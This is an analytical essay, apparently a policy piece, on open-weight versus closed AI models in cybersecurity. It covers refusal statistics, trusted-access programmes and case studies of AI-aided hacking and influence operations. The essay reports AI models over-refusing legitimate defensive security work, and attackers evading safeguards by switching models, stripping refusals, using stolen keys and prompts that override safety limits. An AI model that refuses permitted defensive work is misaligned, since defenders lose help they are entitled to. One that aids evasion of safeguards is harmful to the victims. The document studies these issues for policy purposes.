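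There is much less evidence that refusals increased the damage. That claim can be true only if the refusals came while the intruders still had access or while some stolen credentials still worked. This is possible, since the team was still finding out which credentials the agents had taken. Evidence that the intruders used a stolen credential during the hours lost to refusals would strongly support the claim, but Hugging Face's disclosure describes none.

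A third claim is that the safeguards on closed models failed to stop the attack. This claim fails its hoop test because it requires the safeguards to have been on, and OpenAI had turned off or weakened most of them.

Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing*, cautions against applying these categories rigidly, because researchers with different assumptions can treat the same evidence as a hoop test or a straw-in-the-wind test. Someone who thinks Hugging Face would have wanted to keep its logs in-house from the start will interpret its switch to GLM-5.2 differently from someone who attributes the switch entirely to the refusals.

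### If an open-weight model carried out the next attack

The same standards apply to evidence for restrictions. If a criminal group used an open-weight model to shut down a hospital, many people would take the attack as proof that releasing weights is unsafe.

If a group used an open-weight model in a ransomware attack that shut down a hospital, the case would prove that such an attack can happen and refute anyone who had said that open-weight models are harmless. To show that the model's release caused the damage, investigators would need evidence about what the group could have done without it. The hoop test, which the causal claim must pass to remain plausible, is whether the model did something the group could not easily have done with older tools. If ordinary ransomware would have shut the hospital down just as quickly, the release made little difference. A smoking gun would be records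 showing that the group had failed with other tools, that closed models had blocked it, and that it succeeded soon after downloading the open-weight model.

Even that evidence would show only the release's effect on one hospital, not on total harm. Attacks that the same model helped prevent are harder to see, because a hospital that fixed a flaw in time has no attack to report.

One important exception is an event whose damage outweighs all the plausible benefits of a release. That event alone would show that the release had been a mistake, without any estimate of how often such events happen. A pandemic started with the help of an open-weight model could be such an event, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries about this kind of case. Harms on that scale are too severe to wait for a first case as evidence.

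### When nothing has happened yet

Supporters of open weights also point to feared disasters that did not occur. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in the newsletter Interconnects in April 2026, Nathan Lambert recalls two waves of fear that open-weight models were extremely dangerous, one when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and another when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and writes that both "came and went".

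A quiet year after a model's release is strong evidence against a warning only if the warning implied that a quiet year was unlikely. If someone was 90% sure that the release would bring a wave of attacks within a year, and no wave came, the likelihood ratio is ten to one in favor of someone who was sure that nothing would happen. If they had predicted a 1% chance of a catastrophe, the quiet year would be almost no evidence against them, because they expected a quiet year too.

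Surgeons often want to know the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple formula from the statistician James Hanley. If none of n patients has had the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

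The formula gives the highest risk per exposure that is still plausible after no events have occurred. If each exposure carries a risk p and exposures are independent, the chance of no events in n exposures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Suppose developers have released 40 capable open-weight models and none has led to a catastrophe. The upper limit on the risk is then 3/40, or 7.5% per release. If the true risk were 0.5% per release, the chance of 40 clean releases would still be about 82%, so it would be hard to tell that risk from zero using this record. It would take 3,000 clean releases to bring the limit down to one in a thousand. Even at that level of risk, a catastrophe that killed a million people would mean an average of a thousand deaths per release.

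Counting smaller units, such as users or days, doesn't solve the problem. The limit per user is tiny, but the risks add up across many users. Whatever the unit, a record with no events is still consistent with an average of up to three events in a future period with the same exposure.

The exposures also have to be independent, and uses of the same model are not. If 10,000 criminals fail to build a weapon because the model lacks one piece of knowledge, their failures are closer to one observation than to 10,000. Cost also limits n, by Lambert's own argument. He guesses that running a model on the scale of Claude Mythos would take around 100 high-end chips and cost about $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could use it than could download it. Having fewer users lowers the danger, but it also means that evidence of safety builds up slowly.

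The 3/n figure is the highest rate that the record does not rule out by this standard, not an estimate of the risk, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such limits can mislead when used in later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Analysts should start from what they already know about the risk and report the whole range of uncertainty. If they instead assume they know nothing, the estimate still depends on how they express that assumption. After 40 clean releases, starting with every rate equally likely gives an average estimate of 2.4% per release, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard assumption, gives 1.2%.

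*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that estimates become even more pessimistic when people combine several risks. If none of ten kinds of catastrophe has occurred in n releases, adding up the limits of 3/n for each kind gives 30/n. But since no catastrophe of any kind has occurred in those n releases, the limit for all ten together is still 3/n. A critic of open weights who added up the separate limits would overstate the danger tenfold.

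A new model raises a more basic problem, because the rule assumes that future exposures resemble past ones. A surgeon's clean record with one operation doesn't show that the surgeon can safely perform a riskier one for the first time. Similarly, the quiet years after GPT-2 are evidence about models with roughly GPT-2's abilities, and a stronger model has no record of its own on the day it comes out. Lambert recognises this himself, calling the danger to computer systems "far more tangible" than the earlier fears and accepting that hacking ability might one day make some releases hard to defend.

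Any estimate for that model has to come from other information, such as its resemblance to earlier models and its test results. Amodei wants testing before release to determine whether open models pose a greater risk, instead of having the question "decided in advance". The same limits apply to closed models, since a clean record for last year's safeguards doesn't show that they will prevent misuse of a stronger model, or that attackers haven't since learned to get past them.

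## How often do safeguards stop legitimate users?

Safeguards blocked legitimate defenders at Hugging Face. Estimating how often this happens requires knowing how many legitimate requests go through, and AI companies have published only partial figures on that. The other evidence consists of users' complaints and a few measurements, the most direct of which used models from 2024.

### Why defenders' requests resemble attackers'

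*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how a piece of malware stays on a computer, which a defender needs to know to remove it and an attacker needs to know to write more. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a request to scan private code for common flaws may be a routine check or the first step of a break-in. Whether such requests are legitimate depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, and the text of a request is poor evidence of either.

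Campbell and colleagues point out that people trying to get round refusals often pose as security researchers, so a developer that took such claims at face value would also trust attackers who lie. Linder and colleagues therefore advise developers to ignore the stated purpose and judge the technical content: how far the answer would advance an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Current models don't do this consistently. Three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for identical actions, because the two requests had different introductions.

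Developers also risk more when a filter lets something through than when it blocks too much. The US government blocked Fable 5 with export controls in June 2026 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify some software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the work was routine defence. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but conceded that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

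### What users and companies report

In August 2026, Andrew Ng wrote in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) that his team had asked two coding agents to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent it had just released. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible lines of attack but then refused to go further. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to hand the job to a less capable model. The team completed the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

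Ng can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help a team examine its own code. Such refusals could hinder attackers, because OpenWorker's code is public and anyone could submit it with the same request. But an attacker could also have used the open-weight models that did the review for Ng, so the refusals probably protected OpenWorker very little. They don't seem to have inconvenienced the team much either, beyond making it switch tools. Anthropic later relaxed this restriction. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, though Anthropic says the model's classifiers still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

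Other users report similar trouble. Rob T. Lee of SANS told the trade publication CSO that when he first tested Fable 5, it passed his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. In *Fuck your AI safeguards*, posted on the blog ./techtipsy in November 2026, an engineer complained that Claude Code had found a security flaw in the engineer's own product and then stopped before making the one-line fix. Anthropic's published list of benign uses for Fable 5 includes fixing simple vulnerabilities, so by the company's own standard this was probably a mistake. Ng adds that several security officers have told him they are frustrated. These accounts are credible, but people whose requests go through rarely write about it.

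The companies' figures lack the detail needed to show how often safeguards stop legitimate users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* repeats Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users and includes both correct and mistaken flags. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the classifiers could have flagged all of it and the total could still have been under 5%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after a September update. Without a starting rate, that could mean a fall from 50 interventions per hundred sessions to 20, or from five to two.

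A survey of security staff could supply the missing rate if it included a question about refusals. In the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 professionals, summarised in OODA Loop's *The best defense against AI attacks*, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, but that category is much broader than refusals.

### Refusal rates in tests

The most direct measurement comes from Campbell and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI. They collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures include vague answers that avoided useful detail, so the rate of flat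 refusals was lower.

The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system (make it more resistant to attack), 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 18.9% for incident response, but none for log analysis. Hugging Face's logs were full of real attack commands, which may be why safeguards stopped log analysis there.

Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The prompts with these words may have asked for riskier things, because the two groups contained different prompts, although the researchers describe them as equivalent in meaning. Vocabulary was also a poor predictor of refusals. A program given only whether a prompt contained such words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation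 of the whole prompt scored 0.83.

Surprisingly, the study found a higher refusal rate for prompts that included a claim like "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders) than for those that didn't, 21.8% against 11.6%. When the researchers removed these claims, the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims themselves caused some of the refusals. The rate was 50% for prompts with both a claim of authorisation and an alarming word, but the study's other percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

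All three models date from 2024, and tests of newer ones give very mixed results. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested models from American companies. Several refused every task in one set, but most refused almost nothing in a harder set that asked only for reconnaissance and a plan. The researchers largely attribute those low rates to the change in the task. In biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) found that three models refused more than half of the prompts that its researchers had written to be legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused a larger share of these benign prompts (57.9%) than of the riskier, borderline ones (51.9%).

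A refusal rate also doesn't show how much better the work would have gone without refusals. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) found that open-weight models with their refusals removed had no consistent advantage over the originals on authorised security tasks.

### Why most flagged requests can be legitimate

Even an accurate filter will stop more legitimate users than attackers if attackers are rare enough. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 0.1% are malicious, and its filter stops 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. The filter would stop 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only 8.7% of the requests it stopped would be malicious.

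If a share p of requests is malicious, and the filter flags a share s of those and a share f of the rest, the malicious share of flagged requests is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). The table keeps s at 95% and varies p and f.

| Malicious share of requests | Legitimate requests flagged | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Malicious share of flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
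| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 12.2%, as in Campbell and colleagues' test | 950 | 121,878 | 0.8% |

A flagged request in the first row is still 87 times as likely to be malicious as a request picked at random, so the low percentage doesn't make the filter useless. But because more than nine in ten flagged users there are innocent, the developer should respond mildly to a single flag. Passing the request to a weaker model may be reasonable, but banning every flagged user would not be.

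The filter stops about 10.5 legitimate requests for every malicious one, so it is worthwhile if stopping a malicious request prevents, on average, more than 10.5 times the harm of blocking a legitimate one. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $20 worth of a user's time, each malicious request stopped has to prevent at least $210 of damage on average. A ransomware attack can cost far more than that, but many malicious requests would have caused no harm even if answered, and a blocked attacker may use another model.

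Averages also don't show how unevenly harm is spread. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of attacks causes most of the damage, while the benefit to defenders adds up across many users. A filter that catches 95% of malicious requests may therefore prevent much less than 95% of the harm, because the most skilled attackers are probably the most likely to get past it. Delays also affect defenders unevenly, since losing ten minutes matters far more during a break-in than in a routine code review.

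A safety margin like the one on Fable 5 needs its own calculation, because a filter could be well worth having even if widening its margin is not. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are malicious, and a wider margin raises the share of malicious requests caught from 95% to 97% and the share of legitimate ones flagged from 1% to 3%. The wider margin would stop 20 more malicious requests and 19,980 more legitimate ones, or 999 legitimate requests for each additional malicious one.

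### Trusted access

Trusted access separates out a group of users in which attackers are much rarer. If vetting cut the malicious share of requests to 0.001%, the same filter would stop about 10,000 legitimate requests per million to catch nine or ten malicious ones, so the developer would have good reason to loosen it for that group. An attacker could still take over a vetted account, which is presumably why both large programmes require strong login security.

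Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In April 2026, the company planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the access levels in May. Vetted defenders using GPT-5.5 met fewer classifier blocks on work such as malware analysis and checking that a fix works. A smaller group could use a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised penetration testing. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive rather than much more capable. The company still blocked vetted defenders' requests for help with stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

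Since October 2026 Anthropic has offered three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
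| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic classes incident response and malware analysis as benign, but professionals may need approval to do this work without interruption. Anthropic warns that even approved users may sometimes be wrongly blocked. An approval letter from Anthropic (2026) directs them to a form for reporting these blocks, which staff then review individually.

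### Small firms, foreign teams and emergencies

Small firms may find the paperwork hard to manage. The ./techtipsy engineer objected to waiting several business days, handing over a passport or other ID, and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic has partly addressed these objections. Its target for Defense Access is now two days, down from the seven business days it gave earlier in October, and individuals can apply. A small penetration-testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Some organisations with a data retention exemption can keep it, but most applicants must accept retention because Anthropic uses the data to watch for misuse.

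Companies that have no security staff and hire outside help after a break-in face another obstacle. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs a second approval to use Claude on clients' systems, which takes about a week. One approved firm can then serve many small clients, which may be more realistic than vetting each one.

Foreign teams can be refused access, or lose it, for reasons that better paperwork can't fix. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. The company says it is working with the US government to make more organisations abroad eligible. But even approved users can lose access because of US government decisions. When the June export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable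 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. This gives a security team in Europe a good reason to keep an open-weight model available, even if Claude never refuses its requests.

Even a two-day wait is long in an emergency. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about four days, so a team that applied when it discovered such an attack might get its answer after the attackers had finished. Bianco writes that every refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand, while attackers can choose models that don't refuse. Teams can avoid the delay by applying before they need access and checking that it works, because on Anthropic's enterprise plans an administrator still has to assign it to users after approval. However, many victims will not have done this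 before an attack.

Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready. For teams that can't run a large model themselves, the fallback may have to be trusted access from a second provider or an open-weight model on rented servers.

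## What do recorded cases of AI-aided hacking and influence campaigns show?

Blocking legitimate users is easier to justify if the same safeguards stop attackers. Most of what outsiders know about whether they do comes from AI companies' reports on banned accounts and from logs that careless attackers left exposed. Sophos (2026) notes that in many break-ins investigators can't tell whether the attacker used AI, so counting cases involving open-weight and closed models can't settle whether safeguards stop attackers. Individual cases can still show how a safeguard performed against someone trying to do harm.

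### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

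Claude's trained refusals did not stop the group at the start. The attack continued long enough to trigger Anthropic's monitoring, and the company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

Critics of safeguards can say that a model trained to refuse such work did most of it. Supporters can reply that the provider noticed the misuse, which it could not have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers. Anthropic says that the abilities the group misused are also crucial for defence, and that its investigators relied on Claude to analyse the evidence.

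Both sides tend to credit or blame the safeguards for more than the report supports. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting stolen credentials that didn't work. Some of the 30 targets may have escaped because the model was unreliable or because their own defences held. The ban probably came too late for other victims. Anthropic has evidence suggesting that once the group had collected the intelligence it wanted, it handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove access that another team already holds, so Anthropic's warning probably helped those victims more than the ban did.

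### Attackers who left their logs behind

In 2026 someone broke into a server owned by a friend of the security researchers at OALABS and used it to attack other targets. Before cleaning the machine, the owner copied the intruder's files, which included full records of more than 1,000 sessions with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* connects the files to breaches of at least 14 companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker gave vague instructions and relied on Claude for most of the skill. He also asked it to edit his résumé, which included his full name. There is no confirmation in the logs that he made any money.

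Across all those sessions, Claude blocked nine requests and Codex blocked one, and the attacker got around most of these blocks. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to profit from data he had already stolen. The OALABS researchers also triggered several blocks just by building a program to read his logs.

One of them, a reverse engineer who signs as Sergei, argues against more restrictions. He thinks an attacker could probably do the same with a less restrictive model, such as the open-weight Kimi, and doubts that even people can reliably tell authorised testing from crime. Whether he is right about Kimi depends on how much skill an attacker would need to use it. An expert could switch models with little loss, but this attacker needed a model that could supply nearly all the knowledge he lacked. If Kimi did that less well, a firm refusal from Claude might have spared some of the 14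 companies.

Supporters of safeguards can also object that both models were at least a generation old. Anthropic has since widened its safety margin, so the ten blocks are weak evidence about how Fable would have responded to the same requests.

Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports the research firm Gambit Security's finding that a lone hacker used the two closed models against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. Whatever safeguards were running on the two services did not prevent the theft, which is one of the largest known to involve AI.

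Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, has the broadest collection of attackers' AI chat logs. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed the logs by mistake and mostly used closed models. Cisco Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection on any platform and that most attackers got past them without sophisticated methods.

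The individual cases vary more than that conclusion suggests. One French-speaking operator used AI to build a system that worked through a list of 9,180 internet hosts and collected files from 54 targets. In another case, a model delivered a working tool for knocking websites offline to someone who already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, and only then objected firmly to helping. A third attacker was refused by one model, switched to another without restrictions, and then copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users. However, some models repeatedly demanded proof of permission before testing a company's systems, and one refused to change anything on them.

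Talos also found that the results depended largely on the attacker's existing skill. Novices produced tools that worked poorly and that they couldn't improve, while experts built highly effective ones. A safeguard that stops only novices would therefore prevent less harm than you might expect from the number of people it stops.

Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support professional testers. He advises companies to build their own defences rather than trust model guardrails. That advice makes sense whether or not developers tighten their models' safeguards, since a company can't control which model its attackers choose.

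### Attackers using other people's accounts

The attacker in the OALABS case used a copy of Claude Code belonging to a software developer, whose server someone had compromised in February 2026. The developer also used that installation, so at least some of the attacks would have appeared to Anthropic to come from an ordinary customer.

Anthropic repeatedly found attackers stealing API keys in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These keys are codes that let a customer's software use a model, so the customer paid for the attackers' use. One French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked, and took data on party donors and members as well as student application records, some of them about minors. Affiliates of the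 extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack others.

Stolen access weakens both account bans and trusted-access programmes, because both depend on the account holder being the person using the account. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off its rightful owner. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed to gain access to it.

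Other groups in the same report had done considerable damage before Anthropic stopped them. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and retrieved citizens' names and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

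Anthropic also found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models involved in all the hacking cases. This is encouraging evidence for strict safeguards, but Fable was on sale for only part of the period, and criminals may have had little reason to try it while Opus did what they wanted. The finding also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. A year of similar results, with Fable in wide use, would be much better evidence.

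### Influence campaigns

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The operators of both were in countries where they had to disguise their location to use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's ban on access from Russia did not keep the Russian operators out.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that a Russian operation ran in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, wrote much of the centre's research themselves. The operation used ChatGPT to help with forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, and some of its false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The Iranian operation pitched articles under the names of seven invented journalists.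 OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operation's social media comments attracted little attention.

The operators also used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their own success. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says these reports claimed coverage in news outlets and, in one case, a response from a member of the European Parliament. The operators had reason to exaggerate, since they were writing to their bosses. OpenAI checked the campaigns' impact and found that stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

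OpenAI found both campaigns and shut down their accounts, which supporters of safeguards can cite as evidence. But the Iranian articles OpenAI identified date from July 2025 to October 2026, so that campaign had been placing stories for well over a year. OpenAI also said both operations closely resembled those from before AI, with AI making "some of the workflows easier". If so, access to ChatGPT may not have added much harm, and losing it may have been only an inconvenience.

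Anthropic has published nine cases of influence campaigns and rates each on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. It rated a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites at two. The network had published at least 8,913 articles, but most got little visible response, and Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, before the sites could find a real audience. That is a fair description of the audience, but Claude had already produced or rewritten thousands of articles by then, so the writing was not stopped early.

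A Russian operation in the Central African Republic went further. Its content aired daily on a local radio station, and Anthropic rated it at four. Claude refused one especially dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and the operator used anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected someone, though the rest of the campaign continued. Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from outside investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, so the discovery did not depend on Anthropic's monitoring alone.

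### Open-weight models exposed to the internet

Self-hosted models have no provider to publish reports about banned accounts, so researchers have to look for misuse in other ways. They often find opportunities for harm rather than actual harm.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports on the 293-day study by SentinelOne and Censys, which found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running models through Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting, that anyone on the internet could reach. The most common models came from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, usually in small versions that fit on ordinary hardware. At least 201 of the computers, about 0.1%, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore safety limits. The true number is higher because the researchers could see only some of the instructions.

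The SentinelLABS study measured exposure rather than attacks, but others lost that distinction when they retold it. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, states that hackers are exploiting thousands of these models for scams, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. SentinelLABS had described what an attacker could do with the exposed machines, which is a good reason for their owners to secure them but doesn't establish how many criminals have used them.

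Some attackers have tried to use exposed AI models for hacking. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Symantec, another security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). One attacker sent a complete set of instructions for an agent that would find new targets, steal data and install software to mine cryptocurrency without asking a human for approval. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not run them, so there was no victim, and the case does not show how well a real model would have carried them out.

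A reasonable argument for restricting open weights is that nobody would ban an attacker from these machines. But the tool in Symantec's case also searched for gateways to companies' paid commercial accounts, and its instructions were partly meant to get commercial models to comply. Since an attacker could download the same models, hijacking an exposed machine mainly provides free computing power and a place to hide. Securing the server would remove both without restricting open weights. SentinelLABS doesn't conclude that open weights are inherently a problem, but it wants developers to monitor for misuse after release and coordinate their response.

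### Attackers who combined several models

Many attackers use both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says they may use different models at different stages of an operation, which makes it hard to label a case "open" or "closed".

Accounts of Chinese groups combining Claude with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, show how hard such cases are to interpret. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes an operator who used both models in intrusions across four countries. It also describes a separate campaign whose targets included the historical archives of a Taiwanese political party and an Indonesian ministry. An operator's language and choice of targets don't establish who is paying, though some people call such groups state-linked. Hunt.io also refers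 to the models as commercial. If the operator reached DeepSeek through a hosted service, its provider could have monitored and banned the account, as Anthropic could.

In a case investigated by Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, an attacker's agent used DeepSeek to pick out three vulnerable systems in minutes, which would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. The news site Forkast adds that OpenAI's safeguards blocked the requests that broke its policies. This supports the case for safeguards, although critics can point out that the attacker also had access to DeepSeek.

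The name a model is sold under does not always identify the model being used. Google reported in 2026 that some "custom" criminal models were wrappers that passed requests on to a mainstream company's commercial model. Anyone who believed the sellers' advertising would blame models built for crime when the requests had gone to a closed model with safeguards. Conversely, Anthropic found a group selling cheap access to "Claude" that secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details.

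Reports of a July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems do not establish which AI model was used. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says that AI agents compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. TechRadar calls the attack "fully open source" in its headline, which could mean the agents' software, the model, or both. Tenable says Taiwan's digital ministry has confirmed the attack, while TechRadar reports that the ministry declined to comment. Until investigators identify the model, the case is poor evidence for either side of the argument about open weights.

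The most informative mixed case came to light in November 2026. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis examined the operator's entire set-up. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit weaknesses. Chinese open-weight models also refused to give hacking instructions, and their replies included lectures about the law. The operator then turned to locally run models with their refusals removed. These worked less well, made frequent mistakes and had too little computing power. The agents also passed over a Honduran military base because they classed it as outside their assignment.

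The operator still succeeded against some targets. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services and the theft of medical and personal data. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the stolen data came from organisations in three countries. Taiwanese investigators suspect that hackers sold patient data to funeral homes. The investigators have identified three suspects and detained two, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026).

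This evidence can be used to argue both for and against restrictions. Refusals forced an attacker to use worse tools, as supporters of refusals hope, but the attacker still stole the records of people who had called for an ambulance. Those who want to restrict open weights can blame the modified local models, while their opponents can point out that the Chinese models refused as originally released.

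The supporters of refusals have the stronger claim, because the same person tried both kinds of model and Acronis could see that the ones that didn't refuse performed worse. But much of the difference may come from the operator's hardware. Someone able to run a much larger open-weight model with its refusals removed might have lost little by switching, as the attacker in Talos's logs apparently did.

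### Did the safeguards fail or work?

Refusals and monitoring are different safeguards, and one can fail while the other works. This is why a developer can announce that it has banned a hacker and cite the ban as proof that its safeguards work, while critics cite the hacker's use of the model as proof that they failed, and both can be accurate. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the refusals failed and the monitoring eventually worked. In the OALABS case, the refusals mostly failed, and it was the owner of a hacked server who discovered the attacker.

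A ban helps victims to the extent that it prevents harm. Suppose an operation would cause total harm H without interference, a share s of that harm occurs before the ban, and the attacker later causes a share r of the remainder with other tools. The ban then prevents (1 − s)(1 − r)H. With invented figures, if a fifth of the harm occurs before the ban and the attacker later causes a quarter of the rest, the ban prevents 60% of the harm. If four fifths occurs before the ban and the attacker still causes a quarter of the rest, it prevents 15%. If only a fifth occurs before the ban but the attacker causes nine tenths of the rest, it prevents 8%.

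Time to detection helps estimate s, but companies seldom publish it. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign states when the company noticed the activity but not when it began. The available figures suggest that speed matters a great deal. Anthropic found that in one of the ShinyHunters breaches, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A ban the next day would not have helped that victim but could have protected dozens of later ones. Only a refusal, or a classifier that acts immediately, is likely to be fast enough to protect the first victim.

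The hacktivist had got into 14 of 42 targets before the ban. It is unclear how many of the other 28 the ban spared, because some may have had defences that would have held anyway. Investigators could look at what happened to those 28 afterwards. If someone breached many of them by the same route within a few months, the ban had only postponed the damage.

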